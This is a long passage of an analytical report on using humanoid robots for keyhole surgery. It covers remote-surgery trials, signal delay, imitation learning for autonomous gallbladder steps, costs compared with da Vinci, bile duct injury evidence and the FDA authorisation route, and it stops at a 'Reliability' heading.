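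| Prostate or kidney, Shanghai to Kuwait (*The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care*) | 5 | 7,000 km | 164 ms | Local surgeon never took over | Local surgeon |
| Various, Brazil (*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery*) | 5 | Not stated | 12 ms | 4 completed, 1 converted | Bedside team |
| Prostate, Florida (ABC News) | 1 | 56 km | Not stated | Completed remotely | Surgeon in the room |

The Florida operation is part of a study that had already included nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola, which are more than 11,000 km apart. AdventHealth, the hospital group running the study, says the first took place on 14 June 2025.

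The only failure in the Chinese randomised trial was in the local group, where a piece of equipment crushed a cable before the patient was anaesthetised. The operation went ahead three days later. All 32 remote operations succeeded, but the group was small, and even if remote surgery failed 9% of the time, about one trial in 20 of that size would have no failures. The surgical teams also judged their own success, every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, and at least one author works for the robot's manufacturer.

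Nine of the 72 patients withdrew because they lacked confidence in Chinese surgical robots or in remote surgery, and most of them chose da Vinci instead. Patients would probably be even more reluctant to accept a humanoid.

The gallbladder trial is the closest match to the pig operations. Surgeons spent an average of 32 minutes at the console when operating remotely and 36 minutes when operating locally, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They stopped using the robot in one operation because of severe inflammation and scarring. In another, the signal dropped for three seconds and the robot went into standby until the signal returned, but the patient was not harmed.

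Brucchi and colleagues warn that these results come from expert centres with engineers on hand and specially prepared networks. The Brazilian series adds evidence from a public health system, although it also used a hospital network with an unusually short delay. Remote surgery clearly works between well-staffed hospitals, but none of these trials put a robot in a place that had no surgeon.

### Distance and delay

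Part of the delay is unavoidable. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal that goes out and back over a cable *d* kilometres long takes at least

2 × *d* / 200 ms

A signal takes at least 28 ms to travel 2,800 km and back, and Wang and colleagues measured 47.5 ms over that distance. The signals between Shanghai and Kuwait covered 28,000 km there and back, which takes at least 140 ms. Better equipment could therefore cut that route's 164 ms delay by at most 24 ms.

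Over shorter distances, the type of connection can affect delay more than distance does. The gallbladder trial had nearly the same delay over 70 km on a 5G mobile network as the randomised trial had over 2,800 km on a dedicated line.

The robot, camera and screen add to the network delay. In the stomach operations, the network accounted for only 32 ms of the 226 ms total. Fong and colleagues recommend a total below 300 ms, and ideally below 200 ms.

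The G1 leaves less room for network delay because it took 156 ms to respond to the surgeon's hand even on a local network. Adding the 47.5 ms from the longest Chinese route gives about 204 ms. The camera and headset would add some more, but the total would probably still be acceptable. Adding the Kuwait figure instead gives 320 ms, which is over the limit even before counting the camera. A G1 could plausibly work across a large country, but it would need a faster control system to work halfway around the world.

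Losing the connection is a bigger danger than a steady delay. Fong and colleagues want a network that works 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Ships and field hospitals would often depend on satellites. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* reports delays of a few seconds every five minutes, possibly because the connection was switching between satellites. At that rate, an hour-long operation would have about a dozen delays.

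A humanoid can't simply freeze when the signal is interrupted, because its software has to keep the instruments pivoting at the ports while the patient breathes and the robot's base drifts. In the San Diego system, the computer that calculates the arm's movements is part of the surgeon's console. If the console were in another city, an interruption would cut the robot off from those calculations as well as from the surgeon. Moving that computer to the bedside seems manageable, but the engineers would then have to show that the robot can hold its instruments safely without a signal.

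Signal delay rules out direct remote control in much of space. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and at least several minutes to Mars and back. A robot there would have to do much of the operation itself or help a crew member do it. A space station in low orbit is close enough for remote control if the connection is good.

### What a humanoid would add

The best-supported advantage is that a light robot is easier to move, though miniature surgical robots are even lighter. A ship's crew would also have to bring the rest of the equipment aboard.

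Surgical experiments have not yet shown that walking is useful, since a harness or a chair secured the G1s in the pig and cadaver operations. Legs might help a robot get through a narrow ship or a damaged building, but the crew would probably want to fix it in place once it reached the table, because a robot should not have to balance on a rolling deck while holding instruments inside a patient.

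A robot that can do several jobs could be valuable where staff are scarce. Researchers have had G1s operate, hold a camera, squeeze a ventilation bag and clear up a bottle, but in separate experiments with different equipment and software. They haven't shown one robot moving from job to job over a working day.

A second humanoid, like the one used briefly in the first pig operation, could also let a distant assistant work at the bedside. But two teleoperated humanoids would need two skilled remote operators and two reliable connections.

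If robots could do more of the work themselves, the connection would matter less and fewer distant operators would be needed.

### How a robot learns part of an operation

The most advanced attempt at an autonomous gallbladder operation used da Vinci hardware and an AI system that learned by imitation. Ji Woong Kim's team at Johns Hopkins University described the system in *SRT-H*, published in July 2025.

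In imitation learning, a person controls the robot while a computer records the camera pictures and the robot's movements. A neural network then learns to predict which movement the person made when the picture looked a certain way. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible over all the recorded moments:

Σ ‖predicted movement − demonstrated movement‖²

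Afterwards, the network receives live pictures and its predictions move the robot. Nobody has to write a rule for every shape of gallbladder.

This method's weakness is that small errors accumulate. If the instrument ends up slightly to one side of where the demonstrator would have put it, the next picture differs a little from those in the training data, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. A robot trained only on perfect demonstrations never learns to correct these errors.

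Kim's team dealt with this by dividing the work between two networks. The first uses the pictures to select the next task and outputs it as a short instruction in ordinary language. The second turns the instruction and the pictures into movements. When something goes wrong, the first network can issue a correction, such as an instruction to move an arm to the left, and the second generates new movements for another attempt.

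The researchers tested the system on eight pig gallbladders that had been removed from the body and had not been used in training. In a sequence of 17 tasks, it had to grip the tissue, place clips on the duct and the artery, and cut between the clips. It succeeded on all eight without a person taking control, though more slowly than a surgeon would have.

People did this phase by hand in the San Diego operations, so the autonomous da Vinci hardware was ahead of the teleoperated humanoid on clipping. But the tissue did not bleed or move with breathing, and the system did not have to dissect to reach the critical view of safety or separate a gallbladder from a living liver. Eight successes are also consistent with a fairly high failure rate. A system that worked 69% of the time would succeed on all eight in about one such study in 20.

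A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong has tested autonomy in a living animal, using a dedicated robot called Sentire. CUHK (2025) reports that the robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel by itself. Its controller practised in a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many movements and receives a higher score for those that bring it closer to its goal. The controller then operated the real robot without further training.

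An AI vision model estimated distances from the ordinary camera image, so the robot needed no extra sensors. The software also continually compared the instrument's apparent position with its intended position and reduced the difference. According to CUHK, the system continued to work when the lighting and the tissue's appearance changed.

In its announcement, the university doesn't say how often the robot failed, and it describes separate tasks rather than a whole phase of an operation. The Hong Kong researchers present the robot as a "third hand" for a surgeon, a sensible use for it. Together, the two projects cover a long sequence in dead tissue and short tasks in living tissue, neither of which the G1 has done autonomously.

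### Copying a skill from da Vinci to a humanoid

Michael Yip hopes to copy automated procedures from the da Vinci robot to a humanoid. Whether this is possible depends on which part of the skill has to be transferred.

Recognising the cystic duct and deciding to clip it depend mainly on the camera image, so those skills should transfer to any robot with a similar camera. The path of the instrument's tip should transfer too, if the new robot can follow it. Joint commands can't transfer, because a G1's arm and a da Vinci arm have different joints, but each robot's software can calculate them from the path.

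Kim's earlier work is somewhat encouraging for Yip. The da Vinci's sensors measure the positions of its instruments inaccurately, and imitation learning often failed when the network had to output absolute positions. It worked much better when the network output each movement relative to the tip's current position, because a constant position error then makes little difference.

The same method could help the G1. In bench tests, its straight movements were about 6% too short, an error of 0.3 mm on a 5 mm movement, which the network could correct using the next image. The distorted circles and the delay would be harder to handle, and a network trained on quick responses might overcorrect when the G1 moved late. The network would also have to recognise different instruments, unless an adapter such as DASH let the humanoid hold the da Vinci's own. The team would probably need new demonstrations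 on the G1, but fewer than if it started from scratch.

If the copying works, though, it weakens the case for a human shape. The skill would consist of recognising tissue and moving the tip of an instrument, and neither requires a head, fingers or legs. An engineer could copy the skill to two industrial arms on a cart, which might move the instrument more accurately than a small humanoid.

Yip's argument about data is stronger for skills that use hands, such as opening a package or passing a swab, because factory humanoids could provide many examples of similar movements. Training a robot to work inside the abdomen still requires recordings of surgery. A cheap robot of any shape would let more laboratories make them.

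### Factory robots and soft tissue

General-purpose robot models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, have become good enough for some factory jobs. Engineers can adapt them to different robots. Google DeepMind announced a new model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

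That is strong evidence that humanoids can do useful work without an operator. It says less about surgery, where one failure can affect everything that follows. If a robot had a 96% chance of completing each of the 17 tasks in the Johns Hopkins experiment and could not retry, it would complete the whole sequence only half the time:

0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50

Retrying helps a great deal, as the *SRT-H* results suggest, but it can't undo a cut in the wrong place.

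Gallbladders also stretch and differ from patient to patient, unlike car parts, which keep their shape and are almost identical from one copy to the next. Factory data contain few examples of judging how hard to pull on tissue without tearing it.

The learning methods may transfer to surgery better than the factory skills. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose methods on suture following, in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon sews, and concluded that this kind of help is a feasible goal. It requires training on surgical examples, but not an entirely new kind of AI.

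These models are improving quickly and may soon be able to handle soft tissue. For now, the Mercedes-Benz result is most relevant to the supply room, where a humanoid would also pick rigid objects out of bins and pack them for the next operation.

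## What each kind of robot costs

A G1 humanoid starts at $13,500, while a da Vinci surgical robot costs between half a million dollars and several million, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Humanoid Robots Controlled By Surgeons Did World-First Operation On Live Pigs* (2026). The machine alone is therefore available at "a fraction of the cost" of a dedicated surgical robot, as Shanglei Liu said in The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. But the machine is only part of the cost of an operation, and a humanoid that occupies the operating room for an extra half hour could cancel the whole saving.

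### A G1 that can operate

Unitree charges $13,500 for the basic G1, before tax and shipping. Only the programmable EDU version, with its extra wrist joints, could have removed a gallbladder. Unitree doesn't list a price for the EDU and tells buyers to contact its sales team. MIT recorded a quote of $60,000 for an EDU with three-fingered hands, with a purchase date of December 2025. That price included a gantry to hang the robot from, but not the straps to attach it.

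American resellers charge more than Unitree's list price even for the basic robot. RobotShop's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot* lists it at $17,900 including import tariffs, a third above Unitree's price, and a gantry at $1,495. Another reseller, RobotLAB, sells versions from $17,990 to $73,900. One of them, the Pro, has stronger arms that can lift 3 kg, but buyers still can't program it.

The Next Web says surgery needs dexterous hands, which can push the price past $67,000. In the pig operations, a mount gripped the instruments, so such hands weren't necessary. A hospital might therefore save money by buying a G1 with simpler hands, but that robot would be less useful for passing instruments or fetching supplies.

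An adult-sized humanoid might reach better, but suitable ones may not be cheap. In March 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH began taking orders for Tien Kung, a 170 cm research robot, at 299,000 yuan (about $41,000), according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH's full-size research-grade humanoid robot to hit market in Q2* (2025). It has at most 20 joints in its whole body, fewer than the basic G1, so its arms are probably too simple for surgery. When the G1 came out at $16,000, The Robot Report listed the base price of Unitree's 180 cm H1 as $90,000. The H1's arms also have too few joints for keyhole surgery.

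### The rest of the humanoid system

The robot also needs a console and a camera, and Liang and colleagues don't give a price for either. The console's headset is a commercial model, the GOOVIS G3 Max, and is probably a minor expense. The hand controllers are harder to price because they come from the da Vinci Research Kit. A company selling humanoid systems to hospitals would have to make its own controllers or find another supplier. Many hospitals already own a keyhole camera, but not necessarily a 3D one.

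Those parts last for many operations, but the ArtiSential instruments are single-use, and the robot holds two at a time. Each operation on a person would also require sterile covers and either disposable or freshly sterilised mounts. The San Diego team made its own mounts, so they have no market price, and a small production run could make them expensive.

Engineers may cost more than any of this. They helped set up and reposition the robot in the pig operations, and a hospital couldn't count on a university laboratory to provide them for free. If a hospital paid one engineer $120,000 a year and did 300 operations a year with the robot, the engineer would add $400 to the cost of each operation. The engineer's annual pay would be twice the purchase price of MIT's robot.

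### What hospitals pay for da Vinci

The purchase price of a da Vinci is a poor guide to what it costs to use. Intuitive reported preliminary revenue of about $10.06 billion for 2025, when surgeons did more than 3.1 million operations with its da Vinci robots. That works out to about $3,200 per operation for machines, service and instruments.

Intuitive (2026) breaks down its revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Of $2.89 billion in total, $1.73 billion came from instruments and accessories and $685 million from systems, including leases. The remaining $475 million or so was for service. If the shares were similar in 2025, the $3,200 divides up roughly like this:

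| | Share of revenue | Per operation | Per robot per year, at 300 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and accessories | 60% | $1,900 | $570,000 |
| Machine, bought or leased | 24% | $800 | $240,000 |
| Service | 16% | $500 | $150,000 |

Three hundred operations a year per robot is realistic, since Liu Yang's count of just over 10,000 installed da Vincis works out to about 310 each.

These are worldwide averages, and they are probably a little high. Intuitive's revenue includes Ion, its robot for taking samples from the lungs. Hospitals also spent more on machines in 2025 than they needed to replace old ones, because they were expanding their fleets. And a gallbladder removal probably uses fewer or cheaper instruments than the average robotic operation. A hospital would need its own quote before deciding, but the averages are good enough to show what the money is spent on.

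Most of the da Vinci's cost per operation goes on instruments. Even if a hospital got the robot and its service contract for free, it would still spend about $1,900 per operation. A humanoid could therefore save more through cheaper instruments than through its own low price, but nobody has yet shown that its instruments, covers and mounts would be cheaper.

Leasing also makes purchase prices less useful for comparison, because a hospital that leases a da Vinci doesn't have to pay a million dollars upfront. The hospital may still be unable to afford the yearly payments.

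### Why the sticker prices are not comparable

A da Vinci's price covers a finished surgical system, with a console and instruments that work together, while the G1's covers a robot that other people have to turn into one. Unitree calls the G1 a "civilian robot" and asks buyers not to make dangerous modifications or use it hazardously. The company hasn't priced it to account for the costs of surgical accidents.

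Liang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in regulation and liability may partly explain the low price. Liang couldn't yet estimate the final cost, but told DoNews that it rises as the team does more detailed engineering.

The price of a surgical humanoid would depend heavily on how many were sold. Suppose a company spent $100 million on developing one, getting it approved and setting up support for hospitals. If it sold 1,000, each would have to bring in an extra $100,000 to cover that spending, more than seven times the G1's list price. If it sold 10,000, the extra would be $10,000. Mass production of ordinary humanoids would make the arms and motors cheaper, but the $100 million would still be spread over only the surgical ones.

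### Cost per operation

A fairer comparison is the cost of one operation:

cost = (*K* + *S*) / *N* + *I* + *t* × *c*

*K* is the yearly cost of the equipment, which is either its price divided by the years it lasts or the yearly lease payment. *S* is the yearly cost of service, including any engineers. *N* is the number of operations a year, and *I* is the cost of instruments and sterile covers for each one. In the last term, *t* is the number of extra minutes the operation takes, and *c* is the cost of a minute in the operating room.

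Suppose, for illustration, that equipment and service cost $400,000 a year for a dedicated robot and $40,000 for a humanoid. The first figure is close to the $390,000 implied by Intuitive's revenue. The second would cover only the robot itself if a $60,000 G1 lasted no longer than its 18-month warranty, leaving nothing for the console, camera or service. If the G1 lasted three years, it would cost $20,000 a year and leave $20,000 for everything else. Even then, the $40,000 assumption is generous to the humanoid.

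At 300 operations a year, each operation bears $1,333 for the dedicated robot and $133 for the humanoid. The humanoid saves $1,200. If operating-room time costs $40 a minute, also an assumption, 30 extra minutes cancel the difference:

| | Dedicated robot | Humanoid, no extra time | Humanoid, 30 minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and service | $1,333 | $133 | $133 |
| Extra operating-room time | $0 | $0 | $1,200 |
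| Total before instruments | $1,333 | $133 | $1,333 |

At this rate, the redeployments in the pig operations would have cost $960 and $480 if each took the typical three minutes. Faster calibration is worth more than a cheaper robot, because even if Unitree gave the G1 away, the hospital would save at most another $133 per operation, the price of a little over three minutes.

The result depends heavily on how busy the hospital is and what the instruments cost. This table gives the number of extra minutes that would cancel the humanoid's saving, with the same yearly costs and the same $40 a minute:

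| Operations a year | Instruments cost the same | Humanoid's cost $500 less | Humanoid's cost $1,000 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 103 | 115 |
| 300 | 30 | 43 | 55 |
| 600 | 15 | 28 | 40 |

A low price helps most in a hospital that operates rarely, because an expensive robot would stand idle there for much of the year. This supports Liu's argument about small and remote hospitals. Extra operating time may also cost such a hospital less. If the room would otherwise be empty, another half hour adds some wages and supplies but doesn't displace another patient. In a busy hospital, 30 extra minutes on each of 300 operations a year would take up 150 hours, and the hospital might lose more than $40 a minute from the operations it couldn't fit in.

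But a small hospital may be comparing the humanoid with ordinary keyhole surgery rather than with a da Vinci. In that comparison, the humanoid in the example has no saving to offset its extra time. It would add $133 for equipment and $1,200 for the extra half hour, plus the difference in the cost of instruments. To justify the expense, it would have to give patients a better result or allow a surgeon who couldn't otherwise be there to operate.

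The cost of treating complications could also exceed the saving. If one more operation in every hundred led to a complication that cost $50,000 to treat, the average cost per operation would rise by $500, nearly four times the humanoid's equipment and service cost per operation.

### One robot for many jobs

Sharing one humanoid between departments would spread its cost, and Liang and colleagues suggest sharing could also save storage space in hospitals with few resources.

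The timetable seems workable, since 300 operations a year is little more than one per working day, which would leave the robot with hours free. Staff can swap the G1's battery quickly. Emergencies would be harder to handle, because the robot might be on another floor and somebody would have to clean and drape it before it could help.

Sharing the humanoid with other departments would save the surgical department little, because the robot is already a small part of the cost of an operation. If other departments paid half of its $40,000 annual cost, the robot's cost per operation would fall from $133 to $67. Operating-room time costs $40 a minute, so the saving would cover 1 minute and 40 seconds. If sharing added even two minutes of cleaning, draping or calibration while the room waited, it would cost the surgical department money. To keep the saving, staff would have to do nearly all of that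 extra work elsewhere or while preparing the patient.

Wear could make sharing more expensive. A robot that also lifts boxes will wear out its joints sooner, and a knock against a doorway could leave its arms less accurate. Lower accuracy hardly matters for delivering gauze, but it matters for dissecting around a bile duct, so the hospital would probably want to check the arms before each operation. It might also keep a second G1 ready in case the first broke down or overheated, and with two robots it would have less need to share one.

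Much of the system can't be shared. The console, surgical camera and instrument mounts aren't useful for deliveries, and the surgical department would still have to pay for its own software and testing.

Sharing a surgical humanoid with ordinary hospital work would save more if the robot turned out to be expensive, but it would also make less sense. If the humanoid cost $400,000 a year, like the dedicated robot in the example, charging half of that to other work would save $667 per operation. The hospital would then be using an expensive surgical machine to carry supplies, which a simple delivery robot could do.

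The better financial argument for a general-purpose humanoid is the labour it might save in its other jobs. If it reliably did several hours of useful work a day, that alone could justify buying it, and a surgical department could then borrow it at little extra cost. But it would have to work without an operator, and the hospital would still have to pay for the surgical equipment used with it.

### Cheaper dedicated robots

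Humanoids also have to compete with cheaper dedicated robots. A $500,000 machine, at the bottom of the range Ars Technica gives for da Vinci, would cost $50,000 a year if it lasted ten years. At 300 operations a year, that is $167 per operation, compared with $133 for a $60,000 G1 that lasts 18 months. The $34 difference in equipment cost is less than the cost of a minute of operating-room time.

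If the G1 lasted five years instead, it would cost $40 per operation and the difference would grow to $127, or about three minutes. A machine's lifespan therefore matters nearly as much as its price, and nobody has used a humanoid in surgery for long enough to know how long one lasts.

Service would cost more than the cheap dedicated machine. At Intuitive's average of about $500 per operation, service would bring the total to $667 before instruments. A humanoid that needed no service or engineers would save at most $534 per operation, and that saving would disappear if the operation took 13 minutes longer.

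A refurbished dedicated robot could also compete on purchase price. Hospitals would have to check that the manufacturer still serviced it and supplied its instruments, and they would still pay for those instruments at every operation.

There is little sign so far of a price war among dedicated surgical robots. Intuitive's average selling prices for da Vinci were still rising in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue from systems was 19% higher than a year earlier. Hospitals evidently think the robots are worth the money, or at least that the cheaper alternatives aren't yet good enough. Newer rivals might still bring prices down, and DoNews reports that makers of dedicated robots are working on cost as well as size.

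## Patient evidence, approval and safety

Hospitals had 12,094 da Vinci robots by the end of September 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, according to SmartArena's *Intuitive Surgical v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšila tržby o 22 %* (2026). Surgeons had used da Vinci robots on more than 20 million patients by the end of 2025, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). No humanoid has a comparable record. In gallbladder surgery, however, large American studies have linked robotic surgery to more bile duct injuries than ordinary keyhole surgery.

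### What long use can and can't prove

Long use has shown that hospitals can clean, repair and staff dedicated surgical robots, and it has also revealed rare faults. At 3.1 million operations a year, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 operations will appear about 31 times a year. Two pigs, or even a few hundred patients, are too few to reveal such a fault in a humanoid.

But the number of robotic operations doesn't show how the same patients would have done without the robot. Surgeons choose which patients to operate on robotically, and hospitals may buy a robot because it is comfortable to use or attracts patients, so robotic surgery can spread without improving results. MedTech Dive reported that out-of-hours da Vinci operations such as gallbladder and appendix removal grew 35% in the last quarter of 2025.

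### Bile duct injuries

Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, compared 25,084 robotic gallbladder removals with about a million ordinary keyhole ones. The operations took place between 2010 and 2019, on patients with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. The researchers counted only injuries so severe that surgeons had to connect the bile ducts to the small intestine within a year.

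These injuries followed 0.7% of robotic operations and 0.2% of the others, after adjustment for age, illnesses and other differences. That is about one extra severe injury for every 200 robotic operations. Overall complication rates were nearly the same, at 20.5% and 20.6%.

The two groups of patients differed. Patients who had robotic surgery were more than twice as likely to have a planned operation and less likely to have an inflamed gallbladder, which should have made their operations easier. They also had slightly more long-term illnesses. Surgeons may have chosen robotic surgery partly for reasons that insurance claims don't record, such as unusual anatomy.

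Kalata and colleagues tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects which treatment patients get but shouldn't otherwise affect their results. They used the share of gallbladder removals that surgeons in each region had done robotically the year before. Patients in regions where this share was high were more likely to have robotic surgery, whatever their anatomy. This makes the comparison a little like random assignment, provided the regions quick to adopt robots didn't have more injuries for some other reason.

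With this method, the injury rates were 0.4% for robotic surgery and 0.2% for ordinary keyhole surgery, or one extra injury for every 500 robotic operations. This lower estimate is probably the better one, but it still favours keyhole surgery.

*Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a newer study, grouped patients by their risk of a poor result and reported more bile duct injuries with robots in every group.

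| Severe bile duct injuries | Robotic | Ordinary keyhole |
|---|---|---|
| All patients (Kalata and colleagues) | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| With the instrumental variable (Kalata and colleagues) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Hospitals doing the most robotic gallbladder removals (Kalata and colleagues) | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Hospitals doing the fewest (Kalata and colleagues) | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Low-risk patients (*Patient Complexity*) | 0.47% | 0.15% |
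| Medium-risk patients (*Patient Complexity*) | 0.66% | 0.21% |
| High-risk patients (*Patient Complexity*) | 1.03% | 0.33% |

Low-risk patients were injured more often with a robot than high-risk patients were without one. But the robotic rate is almost exactly 3.1 times the non-robotic rate in all three risk groups. Real groups seldom agree so closely, so the researchers may have used a statistical model that assumes the same relative effect for everyone. The newer study, like Kalata and colleagues', used Medicare patients, so it probably includes some of the same people and doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

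### Inexperienced surgeons or a worse method

A likely explanation is that many surgeons were still learning to use the robot. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* reports that 87% of the surgeons studied had done fewer than ten robotic gallbladder removals. Injuries became rarer with experience, and the researchers estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery.

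That estimate is shaky because very few surgeons can have reached 300 operations in the study, which covered 15,145 robotic operations by roughly 4,400 surgeons, an average of fewer than four each. The surgeons' real experience was probably greater, though, since the patients were about 73 years old on average and the surgeons had presumably also operated on younger people whom the study didn't count.

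Experienced surgeons seem to do much better. Porter and colleagues cite reports covering more than 4,000 robotic gallbladder removals with major injury rates of 0.0 to 0.1%. They also cite a 2025 analysis of about 1.07 million urgent operations that found no significant difference in injuries between the methods. In large national databases, the odds of conversion to open surgery were about half as high with a robot.

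Fewer conversions to open surgery are good for patients if the robot lets surgeons finish difficult keyhole operations safely. But the conversion rate also falls when surgeons persist with keyhole surgery after it would be safer to convert. The evidence on recovery is also unclear. *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery in hepatobiliary procedures*, a review of studies of liver, gallbladder and bile duct surgery, reports mixed results for pain and length of hospital stay. Few of the studies asked patients about their recovery in a standard way.

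These findings are compatible, because a robot can be safe when experts use it and still injure more patients while thousands of surgeons learn to use it. Newer robots and better training may also have narrowed the gap since 2019.

This is a problem for the idea of sending humanoids to small hospitals. A surgeon there who removes 50 gallbladders a year would need six years to do 300 with the robot, while those patients could have had an ordinary keyhole operation by the method their surgeon already knew. A very experienced remote surgeon would avoid part of this problem, but the bedside staff would still have to learn.

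A randomised trial could settle whether robots cause more bile duct injuries, but it would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between injury rates of 0.7% and 0.2%, researchers would need about 2,800 patients in each group. If the rates were 0.4% and 0.2%, they would need nearly 12,000 in each. The first trials of a surgical humanoid will be far smaller, so they won't be able to show that operating with one is as safe for the bile duct as ordinary surgery.

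### Routes to the American market

A company can sell a surgical robot in the United States after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the robot is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. For this process, called 510(k) clearance, the company compares the two devices' purpose and technology and tests whether any differences make the new one less safe or effective. Intuitive has used this route for da Vinci, and LivsMed used it for the ArtiSential instruments in the pig operations.

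If nothing similar is on sale, the company can request a De Novo classification, which creates a new type of device. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, and class III carries the most risk. To put a new device in class II, the FDA has to conclude that its general rules and special controls written for that type of device give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Later companies can then seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their devices with the first one. A device too risky for this route needs premarket approval, which usually takes much more clinical evidence.

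Before any of this, a company usually has to test its robot on people. If the robot could seriously harm them, the company needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics committee. The San Diego team's approval came from its university's animal care committee and doesn't cover human patients.

A surgical humanoid seems more likely to reach the American market through the De Novo route than by a claim of equivalence to da Vinci. A company could argue that the two are equivalent because both move keyhole instruments under a surgeon's control. But a humanoid that relies on software to keep its instruments' pivot points fixed, and that might fall over, raises safety questions that da Vinci doesn't. Versius, the British robot with separate carts, received American authorisation for gallbladder removal through De Novo in 2024, although its purpose was much the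 same as da Vinci's.

### Ottava

Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, the robot with arms built into the operating table, is a recent example of the De Novo route. Johnson & Johnson (2024) announced on 12 November that the FDA had allowed a trial in patients. The company then tested Ottava in gastric bypass, an operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. All 30 operations finished without conversion, and the trial met its main safety and performance targets, according to BriefGlance's *Johnson & Johnson's OTTAVA Robotic System Clears Key Clinical Hurdle*.

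The FDA received the application for Ottava on 18 December 2025. Johnson & Johnson (2026) said in January that the application was based on data from the gastric bypass trial, and that the FDA had also approved a second trial, in groin hernia repair. On 21 July 2026 the FDA (2026) put Ottava in class II and allowed the company to sell it immediately. Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced the decision the next day. The review took 215 days, well over the 120 that the law sets, and ended 20 months after the company got permission for its first trial.

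The FDA's authorisation of OTTAVA covers at least ten operations, including gallbladder removal (Iversen, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson gets FDA nod for OTTAVA robotic surgical system*). The FDA evidently accepted that a robot that can handle a gastric bypass can also handle other operations in the upper abdomen. This is encouraging for a company developing a humanoid, because it might not need to run a separate trial for every operation.

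It also shows that authorisation provides little evidence about patients' long-term results. Thirty patients are enough to reveal common problems, but there is a 74% chance that none of them would have a complication that affects one patient in 100. A gastric bypass also doesn't normally involve dissecting around the bile duct, so little could be learned from the trial about the injuries that Kalata and colleagues counted.

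The FDA requires Ottava's labelling to state that the agency assessed it as a surgical tool and did not assess how well patients' underlying diseases responded to treatment. The company can ask to change the statement if it later submits evidence on those outcomes. The FDA could also have required a study of patients after Ottava went on sale, but decided the earlier trial was sufficient.

A humanoid couldn't use Ottava as its comparison device, because the new type covers only operating tables with built-in robotic arms, and a G1 stands beside an ordinary table. Ottava would also compete with the humanoid for customers. MedTech Dive reports that Ottava is the second major rival to da Vinci in the United States, after Medtronic's robot, which the FDA cleared in late 2025.

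### What a humanoid would have to prove

The FDA attached 16 special controls to Ottava. They don't bind other types of robot, but the agency would probably ask much the same of a humanoid. The table shows how the most relevant ones would apply to the G1.

| What the FDA requires for Ottava | What a company would have to do for a surgical G1 |
|---|---|
| Accurate, repeatable movement and enough reach | Correct the distorted movements and reduce repositioning |
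| Animal tests of damage at the ports when the table moves | Test for damage when the robot's base drifts or its estimate of a port is wrong |
| Electrical, electromagnetic, thermal and mechanical safety | Stop the overheating and show that electrically heated instruments don't disturb the robot |
| Software testing and analysis of hazards | Examine Unitree's software as well as the surgical software |
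| Sterile parts and tested cleaning instructions | Replace the gloves used in the pig operations with sterile mounts and drapes |
| Tests with users, including access to the patient in an emergency | Show that staff can get the robot out of the way quickly |
| A list of compatible devices and permitted operations | Test each instrument with its adapter |
| Results in patients, including conversions and injuries | Run a trial and compare it with an existing method |

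The requirement to list operations and compatible devices limits how general-purpose a surgical humanoid can be. An engineer may be able to attach a new instrument in an afternoon, but the company would have to show that the robot and instrument were safe together before hospitals used them. The robot could still deliver supplies if this didn't damage it or alter its surgical software.

International standards give engineers more detailed guidance. IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, adds requirements for surgical robots to the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. It covers "essential performance", meaning functions whose failure would put the patient at unacceptable risk. For a humanoid, holding the instrument's pivot point at the port would surely be one of these functions.

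### Stopping with instruments inside the patient

An emergency stop that cuts the power, which works well for many factory machines, could make a humanoid's arms drop or the whole robot collapse while its instruments are inside a patient. The San Diego team's robot held its instruments still during planned pauses, but it needed power and working software to do so.

Holding an instrument still isn't always safe either, because it can tear tissue if the patient coughs or the robot's base shifts. Removing it means opening the jaws, straightening the bent wrist so that it fits through the port, and sliding the shaft out along its own axis. But opening the jaws can be wrong if they are clamped on a bleeding vessel, because they may be all that is stopping the blood loss.

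A person should therefore be able to take over. A mount with a quick release would let the bedside assistant free the handle from the robot and withdraw the instrument by hand. The ArtiSential instruments have an advantage here because they are hand-powered and still work once the mount is off. In the pig operations, the team could move one of the robot's arms away for clipping without undocking the whole robot. A company would have to show regulators that staff could do the same after a sudden loss of power, with drapes on and the patient bleeding.

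### Falling over

A da Vinci cart stands on a wide, heavy base and doesn't have to balance. A walking humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so a software fault can become a fall. In 2025 a working group of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively. Such a standard would help engineers assess falls, but it is meant for factories, and a surgical humanoid could fall while its instruments are inside an unconscious patient.

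The harness used in the pig operations avoided the problem. A company could do the same with a rigid stand or a lockable wheeled base, which would make approval easier.

### Reliability

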